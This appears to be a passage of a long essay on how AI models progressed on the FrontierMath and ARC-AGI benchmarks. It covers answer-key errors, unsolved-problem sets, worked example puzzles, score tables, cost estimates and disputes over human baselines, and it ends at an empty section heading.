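According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, version 2 of the benchmark, released on 12 June, corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4. It also removed 5 problems from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), more than the number of early flags suggested. The corrected benchmark has 338 problems, including 43 in Tier 4. Two of those 43 are public samples, which leaves 41 for testing.

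The true error rate was about eight times the 1 in 20 that Besiroglu and colleagues reported at launch. The most likely reason is that reviewers can't spend days re-solving each problem, and a mistake deep in a long calculation is hard to spot by reading. By 2026, models could redo the calculations for every problem and show where their results differed from the official answers.

### How wrong answers hide progress

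A wrong answer key puts a ceiling on the score. Suppose a test has 100 problems and the official answer to 40 of them is wrong. A model that solves every problem correctly gets credit for only 60. If the errors fall equally on easy and hard problems, and a model never hits on a wrong official answer, its score is

$$s = p(1 - e),$$

where p is the share of problems it really solves and e is the share with wrong answers.

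| Problems really solved | Score if 5% of answers are wrong | Score if 40% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 30% |
| 80% | 76% | 48% |
| 95% | 90% | 57% |
| 100% | 95% | 60% |

The effect would have been minor at the error rate reported in 2024, but it is serious at 40%, because a model that can solve nearly all the problems scores only a little over 50%. The errors also shrink the gaps between models, so two models that can solve 80% and 95% of the problems score only nine points apart.

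The same formula gives a rough estimate of what models would have scored on the original FrontierMath without the errors. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 original problems had errors, so the maximum score was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would correspond to about 60% on sound problems. For Tiers 1–3, the maximum was about 57%, and the same model's 50% would correspond to about 87%, which is what Claude Fable 5 scored after the correction. These are upper estimates, since models may still have received credit on some of the flawed problems, but they suggest that a model could have scored above 85% on Tiers 1–3 by March 2026 with a sound answer key.

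Errors of this kind can also mislead people about what models can do. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an October 2025 essay in which Burnham argued that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of then-current models, which had solved 57% of the problems at least once. The audit later found that only 58% of the problems had been free of errors, so some of the models' apparent limit may have come from errors in the answer key.

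But the correction doesn't explain the whole rise on Tier 4. Even if GPT-5.4 Pro's true level in March was 60%, Claude Fable 5 was well ahead of it three months later.

### Problems that nobody had solved

In January 2026, Epoch AI released a pilot set of 14 problems called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, paid for the set, and Epoch AI owns it. Mathematicians had tried and failed to solve every one of the problems, so there was no answer key that could contain errors. In the launch essay, Epoch AI recorded the contributors' guesses of how long the best-placed mathematician, working full time, would need for an even chance of solving each problem. The guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and the contributors warned that they might be no better than noise.

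Some unsolved problems ask for something that is hard to find but easy for a computer to check. One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with +1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. To check a proposed grid, a program only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows. But there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill the grid, which is far too many to try one by one.

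Other problems ask for a method that works for every whole number. The checking program, which Epoch AI calls a verifier, runs the submitted method on large numbers for which nobody knows a solution. Success is strong evidence that the method works in general, though it isn't a proof.

This design favours concrete constructions, mostly in combinatorics and number theory, and leaves out questions that mainly need a new theory rather than a new object. Some of the problems may have no solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that the share is very likely more than 10% and probably less than 40%. Because a solution becomes public once someone finds it, Epoch AI retires solved problems and gives no percentage scores. Instead, it sorts the problems by importance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough".

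At the launch, Epoch AI thought it likely that AI systems would soon solve problems that no human had solved. In Epoch's early attempts, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could usually solve easier variants with known solutions, but they sometimes recognised the real problems as open and gave up.

The first solution came about two months later, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to settle a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points). Epoch AI then found that three other models could solve the problem at least some of the time. Brian had rated it moderately interesting and planned to publish the result. In July, Epoch AI decided that the problem had been below its minimum standard for importance and removed it. This is a fairly clear case of the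 moving goalposts that critics of AI benchmarks often complain about, although Epoch AI was open about the change.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the set had grown to 50 problems by 31 July 2026 and that AI had solved three of them. Two more results in August were harder to classify. An Anthropic researcher credited the Hadamard matrix to three people and Claude, and Epoch AI provisionally marked that problem as solved by AI. The other problem, which Epoch AI had rated a major advance, asked for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have exactly the symmetries of the Mathieu group M23. The team that found one had used AI, and one member said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI marked this problem as solved by humans.

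In September, Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI", for results in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously, and relabelled several problems. It suggested counting these results as AI solutions in analyses that must classify each solution as either human or AI. By late 2026, AI had solved at least four problems if "human + AI" results are excluded, and more if they are included. Either way, most of the 50 problems seem to have still been open.

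Epoch AI removed two questions because their verifiers would not reliably recognise a correct solution. One of the questions asked for an algorithm to decide whether a knot can be untied by passing the string through itself once. The launch essay had used this algorithm as an example of a breakthrough.

### The comparison with a mathematics department

The December 2024 comparison holds up well on breadth. Tier 4 draws on many fields, and each problem is built around a technique from its author's own research. A single professor would probably fail most of the problems, while a large department would have someone suited to many of them. A system that solves 40 of 41 has more breadth than any individual mathematician.

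But a department also chooses its questions, develops theories and proves its results, and Tier 4 tests none of these directly. A program checks the final answer, so a model could get full credit on Pantone's problems by using numerical shortcuts. A contributor whose problem was still unsolved in January 2026 thought models failed it because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. On a test of final answers, a model loses credit for this only when the assumption is false, though it is a serious fault in research.

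Epoch AI's next test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), consisted of 68 important unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős and chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved five, using more than $220,000 of computing in total.

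Two out of 68 is a better result than it looks next to 97.6%, because mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems, some of them for decades. A mathematics department that settled five of them in a year would have done very well. The Lean requirement also adds a great deal of work. An earlier AI result on an Erdős problem took 18 pages as an ordinary proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

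GPT-6 Astra has produced other results that a department would be proud of. OpenAI used it to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported OpenAI's results on other long-standing problems, in fields from group theory to lattice cryptography. By September 2026, the comparison no longer looked like an exaggeration, at least for solving problems.

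Tier 4 scores were a weak guide to performance on Bloom's problems, though. OpenAI's figures put Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on Tier 4 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83%, but neither model solved any of Bloom's problems within the $300 budget.

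## ARC-AGI-1: a puzzle test expected to take years

In 2019 François Chollet, a Google researcher, published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Its puzzles need almost no knowledge, unlike FrontierMath's problems, which need mathematics that few people know. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, but the AI systems of the time failed. The test later became ARC-AGI (for "artificial general intelligence"), and its designers call the original version ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from its harder successors.

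### One puzzle, worked through

The solver usually sees about three pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows an input and the output that a hidden rule produces from it. The solver then gets a new input and has to draw its output.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, includes a puzzle in which a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. A miniature version, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells, might look like this:

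```
Example 1
Input            Output
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
R . . . B .      . . . R B .
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
```

Example 2
Input            Output
. R .            . . .
. . .            . . .
. . .            . R .
. B .            . B .

New input        Output
. . . . . .
B . . . . R      ?
. . . . . .
```

Red moves right in the first example and down in the second. In the new input, neither direction takes red to blue, so a solver that has learned only "move right or down" cannot solve it. A person sees that red moves to wherever blue is, and puts red in the second cell of the middle row.

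The real grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with ten colours. The solver must also work out the size of the output grid, and gets credit only if every cell is right. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, and later contests allowed two. Each puzzle is supposed to have its own rule, but all the rules use what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic ideas about objects, contact, counting and symmetry that children have by about age four.

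### Skill and intelligence

AI researchers usually compared systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as chess. Chollet thought this was the wrong measure, because with enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can bring a system to any level of skill without necessarily making it better at learning anything else. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess, but a program can play well without being good at learning.

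He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In his formal definition, each task contributes an average of roughly

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of a working solution still missing, given what the system started with and the simplest program that fits the training examples. In the miniature puzzle, "move right or down" fits both examples but needs changing before it works on the new input. A system that already has the solution in memory gets almost no credit for producing it, because the generalisation difficulty is close to zero.

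Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so Chollet tried to control them through the test's design. Each puzzle gives only a handful of examples, which limits experience, and relies on core knowledge, which gives people and machines similar priors. New rules and a private set of puzzles are meant to stop developers from preparing, because a test that a model could pass by memorising would measure the size of its training data.

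Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach ARC. He suggested program synthesis instead, in which a system writes many short programs, runs them on the example pairs and keeps those that reproduce the outputs. But he called his claims about what a solution would mean "highly speculative". With only 1,000 puzzles, some rules might overlap, and someone might find a shortcut that needed no intelligence, so he planned public contests partly to test for these weaknesses.

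### The slow years

The first contest took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. The winner scored 20% on the private set by trying combinations of simple grid operations until one fitted the examples. No entry based on deep learning scored above 1%, and GPT-3 scored 0% on the public puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the top score had risen only to 33% four years later. GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024 when asked for answers directly. Meanwhile, the best score on MMLU had risen from under 50% to 86.4%.

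Chollet and colleagues concluded that progress towards general intelligence had stalled. The numbers are evidence that training bigger language models did very little to improve the ability that ARC tests, but weaker evidence that the test was hard for the field as a whole, because few people were working on it. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, spent a year asking people in his network about ARC and found that very few had heard of it.

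### The prize and the forecast

On 11 June 2024, Knoop and Chollet launched ARC Prize, a contest with just over $1 million in prizes. The first team to reach 85% on the private set would get the grand prize, which was $500,000 at launch and $600,000 by the end of the year. Knoop described 85% as the lower bound of the human average, though that average came from online workers solving the easier training puzzles. Entries had to run offline on a single ageing graphics chip within 12 hours, or about seven minutes per puzzle. Winners had to publish their code.

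In Patel's *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, a podcast interview released that day, Knoop said that "ARC is going to take years to solve" and that he didn't expect anyone to reach 85% in 2024. He and his co-founder, Chollet, planned a yearly contest on that basis, with a winter break for teams to study each other's published methods.

Knoop relied partly on a rule of thumb he had learned from a statistician at Zapier, "the longer it takes, the longer it takes." By this rule, a problem that has gone unsolved for more than four years will probably stay unsolved for a few more. That is a sensible guess if conditions stay the same, but the prize was meant to change them. Knoop partly recognised this. He called the launch a "moment of contact with reality" that would quickly show whether there were easy ideas nobody had tried, and said he would raise the prize if the test was still unsolved after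 three months.

Chollet was more careful. He thought existing technology had plateaued and that solving ARC would take new ideas. He was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year, but he didn't rule it out. Patel pointed out that scores on other benchmarks had risen slowly and then quickly approached 100%, and asked why the same wouldn't happen with ARC. Chollet replied that this was "an empirical question".

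Chollet gave the same answer to a more specific challenge. Patel told him that friends who were optimistic about language models agreed that scaling alone was not enough. They expected developers to add reinforcement learning that rewarded chains of reasoning that led to correct answers, and thought this would be fairly straightforward work for the next couple of years. Chollet agreed that something of this kind was missing, but his intuition was that it was "the very hard and unobvious part".

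### Programs, retraining and o1

Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Buck Shlegeris, had started work on ARC a few days before Patel recorded the interview. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) had GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle. He took the 12 most promising, showed the model their output, and had it write about 3,000 corrections. The programs that reproduced all the examples then decided the answers by majority vote. The method took six days to develop and scored 50% on a sample of public puzzles, then later 43% on the semi-private set. GPT-4o had scored 5% without it.

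Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. Greenblatt also found that GPT-4o often misread the grids, especially those larger than 12 by 12, so some of its failures came from poor vision rather than poor reasoning. He predicted that ARC-AGI would be one of many benchmarks that "just gets solved by scale", but he gave only a 35% chance that three top engineers with a year and $10 million of computing could get GPT-4o to 85% for less than $100 per puzzle.

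The leading teams in the contest used test-time training. For each test puzzle, they briefly trained a copy of a language model on that puzzle's examples and altered versions of them before asking for the answer. Jack Cole, who pioneered the approach with his team MindsAI, first pretrained a model on millions of artificial ARC-like puzzles. Chollet told Patel that without the extra training on each puzzle, this kind of model scored only 1% or 2%.

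MindsAI raised its score on the private set from 33% to 55.5% during the contest, but won no prize because it kept its code secret. The ARChitects took first place with 53.5%, and nobody won the grand prize. A separate leaderboard allowed commercial models and about a thousand times as much computing. Its best entry, by Jeremy Berman, scored 53.6%, so the extra computing gave entrants almost no advantage.

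OpenAI released o1-preview in September. It was close to what Patel's friends had described, yet it scored only 18% on the semi-private set, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) accepted that the model's chains of thought helped it generalise. But the foundation judged that o1 was "not a departure from the broader paradigm" of fitting a curve to data, and that such systems would still struggle with problems that needed new reasoning.

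When ARC Prize (2024) announced the winners in early December, it called the fact that the test remained unbeaten "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". The contest gave reasonable evidence of what outside teams could do with small computers and public models, but much weaker evidence of what unreleased models inside the large AI companies could do.

### o3

On 20 December 2024, six months after the prize launched, OpenAI announced o3, which also scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. The foundation had tested o3 on the 100 semi-private puzzles at two levels of inference compute. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the model scored 75.7% at the lower level and 87.5% at the higher level, which used 172 times as much compute.

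The price was uncertain because OpenAI had not put o3 on sale. Sherwood News reported that the foundation first estimated the high-compute run at about $3,400 per puzzle, then raised the estimate to as much as $30,000 by the following spring. The estimate rose because the foundation had begun using the prices of OpenAI's much more expensive o1-pro model. Toby Ord (2025), an Oxford philosopher who had argued that the costs made o3 less impressive, noted that the low-compute estimate had also risen tenfold. In December 2025 the foundation switched to the prices of o3-pro, which removed most of the increase.

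| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle, first estimate | About $20 | About $3,400 |
| Cost per puzzle, spring 2025 estimate | About $200 | Up to $30,000 |
| Cost per puzzle, December 2025 estimate | $26 | $4,560 |

A person would do the work for about $5 per puzzle. Even at the higher setting, o3 failed some puzzles that people find easy. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) describes one in which the solver draws lines between single blue squares and colors in blue every rectangle that a line crosses.

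Under the scoring rule, ARC-AGI-1 lasted just over five years, from November 2019 to 20 December 2024. It lasted longer than MATH or either part of FrontierMath, so Chollet's design did well by the standards of the field. Knoop's forecast of how much longer it would last from June 2024 was badly wrong on raw scores.

He can fairly reply that he was forecasting his own contest, in which nobody had produced an open program that reached 85% on cheap hardware. He had said at the launch that the prize would stay open even if someone beat the test privately. But even that narrower forecast looked doubtful, because the foundation reported in its o3 announcement that a large combination of low-compute Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private set. The contest moved to ARC-AGI-2 the following spring, so the forecast was never fully tested on the original version.

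### Did scaling solve it?

In his analysis of o3 for the foundation, Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He also thought the result proved him right about scaling: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results."

OpenAI and its rivals had spent four years training larger models on more data, and the score had risen from 0% to 5%. The methods that did much better all adapted to each puzzle. Greenblatt's method searched for a program, MindsAI retrained its model, and o3 worked through a long chain of thought. Chollet regarded such a chain as a program that the model writes in ordinary language for each new puzzle. He had told Patel in June that the winners would combine deep learning with program search, and he believed o3 had done roughly that.

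He admitted that he was speculating about how o3 worked. The method he described also differed from his proposal in two ways. Its plans were written in words, so another model had to judge them, whereas a computer can test a Python program by running it. And o3, as he understood it, depended on chains of thought that people had written or labelled.

The opposing case starts in September, when the foundation placed o1 within the old paradigm and predicted continued struggles. Three months later, o1's successor scored more than four times as much as o1-preview, and OpenAI had announced no new principle in between. So either more of the old paradigm beat the test, or o1 was the new idea and the foundation had tested it without expecting it to go so far. By early December the foundation had partly changed its mind and called o1 the biggest leap in generalisation in a commercial model since GPT-2,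 but it still thought the solution did not exist.

Token counts also support the scaling view. On the semi-private set, o3 used 33.5 million tokens at the lower setting and 5.7 billion at the higher one, but about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both. At the higher setting, o3 therefore made many more attempts of the same length, rather than searching deeper within each one. The extra compute added 11.8 percentage points, or about 1.6 for each doubling. This resembles Greenblatt's result with GPT-4o, but o3 started from a much higher score, which is what distinguished it from earlier models.

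ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives Chollet some further support. The foundation found that systems using a single ordinary chain of thought usually levelled off at about 30%, whereas the released version of o3 reached 53% at medium effort. It doubted that scaling up earlier models could easily explain the difference. It also disclosed that the December version had taken only text as input, so Chollet was right when he told Patel that language models could read the small grids perfectly well as text.

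On balance, Chollet was right in his narrow claim that pretraining ever larger models and asking them for the answer would not solve ARC-AGI-1 at any reasonable pace. His view that the missing part would be hard to find was much weaker. Patel had described it to him in June, apparently as common talk among people who worked on language models, and OpenAI was selling a working version by September. "New ideas are needed" was true in a sense, but the main new idea was already in circulation when the prize began. Greenblatt overstated the case for scale, which solved the test only after developers had changed what they were scaling.

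### Training on the puzzles

OpenAI told the foundation that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. Chollet had published those puzzles for this purpose, and his 2019 paper assumes that every test-taker can see them, though some people took the training as a reason to dismiss the score. Chollet had objected to a different practice, generating millions of puzzles in the hope of covering the hidden ones, which he called cheating. From what OpenAI disclosed, MindsAI had come closer to doing that than OpenAI had with o3.

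The training could still have helped a good deal, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much. In December, the foundation had not tested a version of o3 without it. The model that OpenAI released in April 2025 had no direct training on ARC, and scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so the foundation left that run off its leaderboard. The released model scored much lower than the December one, but, as with the FrontierMath scores, it was a different model, and it had less inference compute. The lack of ARC training, the change of model or the reduced compute could each account for much of the gap.

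### How much of the test was simple?

Chollet and his colleagues had already acknowledged a more basic weakness. They found that the teams in the 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, although no single entry scored above 20%, and that every successful program used some form of brute-force search. They concluded that much of the test gave little useful information about general intelligence. They also worried that contestants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles, since each score could reveal a little about the answers.

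Later results from much smaller networks made the test look even simpler. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had scored 0%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 7 million parameters that scored 45%, and another with 76,000 that scored 20% after training only on the puzzle it was trying to solve.

If simple search could solve half of the puzzles, o3's 87.5% is weaker evidence of general intelligence. The low scores of 2020 to 2024 are also weaker evidence that AI research had stalled, because entrants in 2020 could have scored about 49% by pooling their programs. The tiny networks support one part of Chollet's view, that performance on ARC depends much more on the right method than on size.

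### The scores since o3

Costs fell quickly. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a program-writing method that scored 77.1% at about $2.56 per puzzle. That was slightly better than o3's cheaper run, for about a tenth of the price. Costs also varied between methods, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

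By then, the designers suspected that models had become too familiar with the format. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, Chollet and colleagues noticed that it called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the standard ARC colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They inferred that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, but could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it raised the scores. They still acknowledged that reasoning models had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

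*PotARCin* (2026) addresses the same doubt without making harder puzzles. It examines whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has learned the rule well enough to apply it in closely related cases.

| Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | Public set, asked directly |
| 2020 | Winner of the first contest | 20% | Private set, brute-force search |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | Semi-private set, asked directly |
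| 2024 | Greenblatt's method with GPT-4o | 43% | Semi-private set, thousands of programs per puzzle |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% | Semi-private set, asked directly |
| November 2024 | MindsAI | 55.5% | Private set, test-time training |
| 20 December 2024 | o3, version before release | 75.7% and 87.5% | Semi-private set, two levels of compute |
| April 2025 | o3, released version | 53% | Semi-private set, medium effort |
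| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | ARC Prize's results |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and others | 98.5% | ARC Prize's results |

Some small models had matched o3's most expensive run by August 2026, when Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B also scored 87.5%. In ARC Prize's *Results* for June to November 2026, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share the top score of 98.5%. The gap between first and fifth place is therefore zero, which gives ARC-AGI-1 the highest possible value, 1, on Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index.

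## ARC-AGI-2: the harder successor

The designers had been working on a replacement for about three years when o3 beat ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. The ARC Prize foundation released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. It kept the coloured grids, the handful of examples and the two attempts, so contestants could reuse their software, but every system initially scored below 5%.

### What the designers changed

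When it launched ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) explained that it had removed every puzzle that any team had solved in the 2020 contest from the evaluation sets, because those puzzles were open to brute-force search. The removal worked against the old programs. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of that contest scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 1.6% on the new version.

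Most of the new puzzles combine several rules. In some, each step depends on the result of the one before. In others, the context changes how a rule applies. For example, the solver has to stack shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side. The foundation had found that reasoning models could reliably discover a single rule that covered the whole grid, but struggled when rules interacted.

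Models also struggled with symbols whose meaning they had to work out from the puzzle itself. In one public puzzle, which no frontier model had solved at the launch, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. Each rectangle gives the colour for shapes with the same number of holes. A miniature version, with x for grey, might look like this:

```
Input                  Output
R R R . B B B B B      R R R . B B B B B
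R . R . B . B . B      R . R . B . B . B
R R R . B B B B B      R R R . B B B B B
- - - - - - - - -      - - - - - - - - -
x x x . x x x x .      B B B . R R R R .
x . x . x . . x .      B . B . R . . R .
x x x . x x x x .      B B B . R R R R .
x . x . . . . . .      B . B . . . . . .
x x x . . . . . .      B B B . . . . . .
```

The key above the line pairs one hole with red and two holes with blue. The tall grey shape has two holes, so it becomes blue, and the wide one has one long hole, so it becomes red. Matching outlines doesn't help, because neither grey shape looks like its partner in the key. Remembering the colours doesn't help either, because the next grid may have a green and yellow key. The solver has to read the top rectangles as instructions rather than as part of the picture. On the real puzzle, models checked for symmetry and tried mirroring the grid, but never treated the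 symbols as having a meaning.

Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public to check that people could solve them. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved all or part of it within two attempts. They then used the success rates to divide the puzzles into public, semi-private and private sets of 120 each, with average success rates that differed by no more than one percentage point.

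This made scores on the three sets comparable, which they had not been on ARC-AGI-1. But ARC Prize (2025) described a drawback that December. If the public and hidden puzzles are very similar, a model trained on a lot of public ARC material has in effect practised for the hidden ones without seeing them.

The foundation also began to publish the cost per puzzle beside every score. It reasoned that a search with unlimited resources could eventually solve any ARC puzzle, so a score without a cost is weak evidence of intelligence. The human testers cost $17 per puzzle, mostly because of attendance fees, and the foundation thought the true figure was closer to $2 to $5.

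### What the designers expected

The designers gave no date by which they expected models to beat ARC-AGI-2. Chollet came closest in his analysis of o3 for ARC Prize, three months before the benchmark's release. Based on early data, he thought o3 might score under 30% on it even at high compute, while a smart person would still score over 95% with no training.

At the launch, the foundation put o3 at about 4% on the cheaper setting and perhaps 15–20% at thousands of dollars per puzzle. Nobody could check the higher figure, because OpenAI never sold that version of the model. In April, ARC Prize found that the version OpenAI did sell scored 2.9% at medium effort, and Chollet and colleagues regarded anything below 5% as mostly noise. Chollet's estimate therefore looks safe, and possibly generous to o3, but it covered only that existing model and not how quickly later ones would improve.

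The prize rules are weak evidence that the organisers thought the benchmark might last more than one season. The 2025 contest, which ran from March to November, offered a $700,000 grand prize to the first team to reach 85% on the private set. The organisers also guaranteed $125,000 in smaller prizes whatever the scores, and had promised to keep the grand prize open until someone won it.

ARC Prize announced in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* that 2026 would be the test's last year as an official contest, but that a $200,000 bonus for reaching 85% would roll forward to 2027 if nobody earned it. The rollover suggests that, a year after the launch, the organisers still thought the test might survive for more than two years under contest conditions, though they may only have been cautious.

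ARC Prize was more definite about what a solution would need. On its page for the test, *ARC-AGI-2*, the foundation wrote that "log-linear scaling is insufficient", meaning that steady gains from multiplying compute would not be enough without new algorithms. By December 2025 it had softened this position and thought that mainly engineering stood between AI and a score of 85%, with new science needed only to get there cheaply.

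### From 3% to 95.8%

| Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, released version | 2.9% | Semi-private set, $2.52 per puzzle |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24% | Private set, offline, $0.20 per puzzle |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | Semi-private set, $0.81 per puzzle |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Semi-private set, $2.20 per puzzle |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | Semi-private set, $77.16 per puzzle |
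| Late 2025 | Poetiq's system with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | Semi-private set, $30.57 per puzzle |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, highest effort | 52.9% | Semi-private set, $1.90 per puzzle |
| Early 2026 | Gemini Deep Think, later result | About 85% | ARC Prize leaderboard |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | ARC Prize's results |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | ARC Prize's results |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | ARC Prize's results |
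| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | ARC Prize's results |

Under the scoring rule, the first large jump came in late 2025, and the test lasted roughly a year. If the Deep Think score was slightly below 85% before rounding, the test lasted until June 2026 at the latest, when Claude Fable 5 comfortably passed 85% in ARC Prize's listed results. That would still be under fifteen months, compared with five years for ARC-AGI-1.

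### Refinement loops

The 54% score came from Poetiq, a company whose software directs other companies' models. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) noted that this software beat Gemini 3 Deep Think by nine points at less than half the price.

The foundation calls this method a refinement loop. For each puzzle, the language model writes a program meant to turn the example inputs into their outputs. The software runs the program on the examples and compares the results with the correct grids. If they differ, the model uses the errors to revise the program, and the software tests it again. Poetiq also combines several independent runs to make the final answer more reliable, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Greenblatt's 2024 method used the same kind of feedback, but with only one round of corrections.

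ARC suits this approach because every puzzle comes with examples to check a program against. Any program that fails an example must be wrong, but one that gets them all right may still fail on the new input, as "move right or down" did in the puzzle with the red and blue objects. In most other fields, someone first has to build a reliable way of checking the work.

The loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle about 38-fold, from $0.81 to about $31. At the time, that could still look like brute force with better guidance.

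Chollet and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include test-time training, which revises a network's weights instead of a program, and long chains of thought in which a model checks and corrects itself. Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens to solve one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, while Deep Think used 138,000 on the same one. Chollet and colleagues expected AI companies to build general versions of these loops into their own products.

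Prices fell quickly. Within weeks, GPT-5.2 almost matched Poetiq's 54% at about a sixteenth of the cost and without Poetiq's software. When Poetiq then applied its software to GPT-5.2, it scored 75% on the public set for under $8 per puzzle, though contamination is more likely on that set.

### Which people count as the human baseline

At launch, the foundation published two human scores for ARC-AGI-2, 100% for a "human panel" and 60% for the average tester. The 100% means that at least two testers had solved each puzzle, which was the condition for including it, and no individual tester had scored 100%.

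That condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because on average nine or ten people tried each puzzle. If each of nine people has a 50% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them will succeed 98% of the time. A puzzle that only one person in nine can solve would still pass about a quarter of the time. About a third of the candidate puzzles had more than one test grid, and solving one grid counted as solving the puzzle.

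*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an essay from the winter of 2025–26, objects to comparing this figure with a single model's score. The panel's 98% on ARC-AGI-1 was one person's actual score, so a reader of the leaderboard would conclude that people found the new test slightly easier, when they in fact found it harder. Using a chart in the technical paper, the essay estimates that about 4.8 testers solved each semi-private puzzle, for an average score of 53% or less.

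Chollet and colleagues give higher averages, including 66% of test grids and 75% when they average by puzzle. According to the essay, the 75% may reflect the easier training puzzles.

But the average probably understates what people can do. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each correct solution, so they could make more money by skipping hard puzzles. The designers counted a puzzle as attempted if a tester had looked at it for more than five seconds. A patient person with no time limit would surely do better. Chollet's guess of over 95% for a smart person may well be right, but the published averages don't test it.

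A less flattering explanation in the essay is that some puzzles have several equally valid answers. If that were true of the whole test, about 50% might be the most that anyone could reliably score. The designers had admitted making some puzzles ambiguous on purpose, which was one reason they allowed two attempts. Later scores make widespread ambiguity very unlikely, because a model could hardly reach 95.8% by guessing. They also disproved the essay's prediction that no system would ever score above 95%, but not until November 2026.

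The date of "human level" depends on which figure one chooses:

| Human standard | Score | When a model passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average tester, the essay's estimate | 53% or less | Late 2025 (Poetiq's system, 54%) |
| Average tester, launch figure | 60% | December 2025 on the public set; early 2026 on the semi-private set |
| Smart person, Chollet's guess | Over 95% | November 2026 (GPT-6.2, 95.8%) |
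| Panel of testers | 100% | Not by November 2026 |

The testers' average score is the fairest comparison for a single model, although they were in a hurry. The panel's 100% shows only that people can solve every puzzle between them, so the AI equivalent would be the pooled answers of nine or ten different models. The scoring rule gives nearly the same result either way, because models went from below 60% to about 85% within a few months.

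### Why the contest fell behind, and caught up

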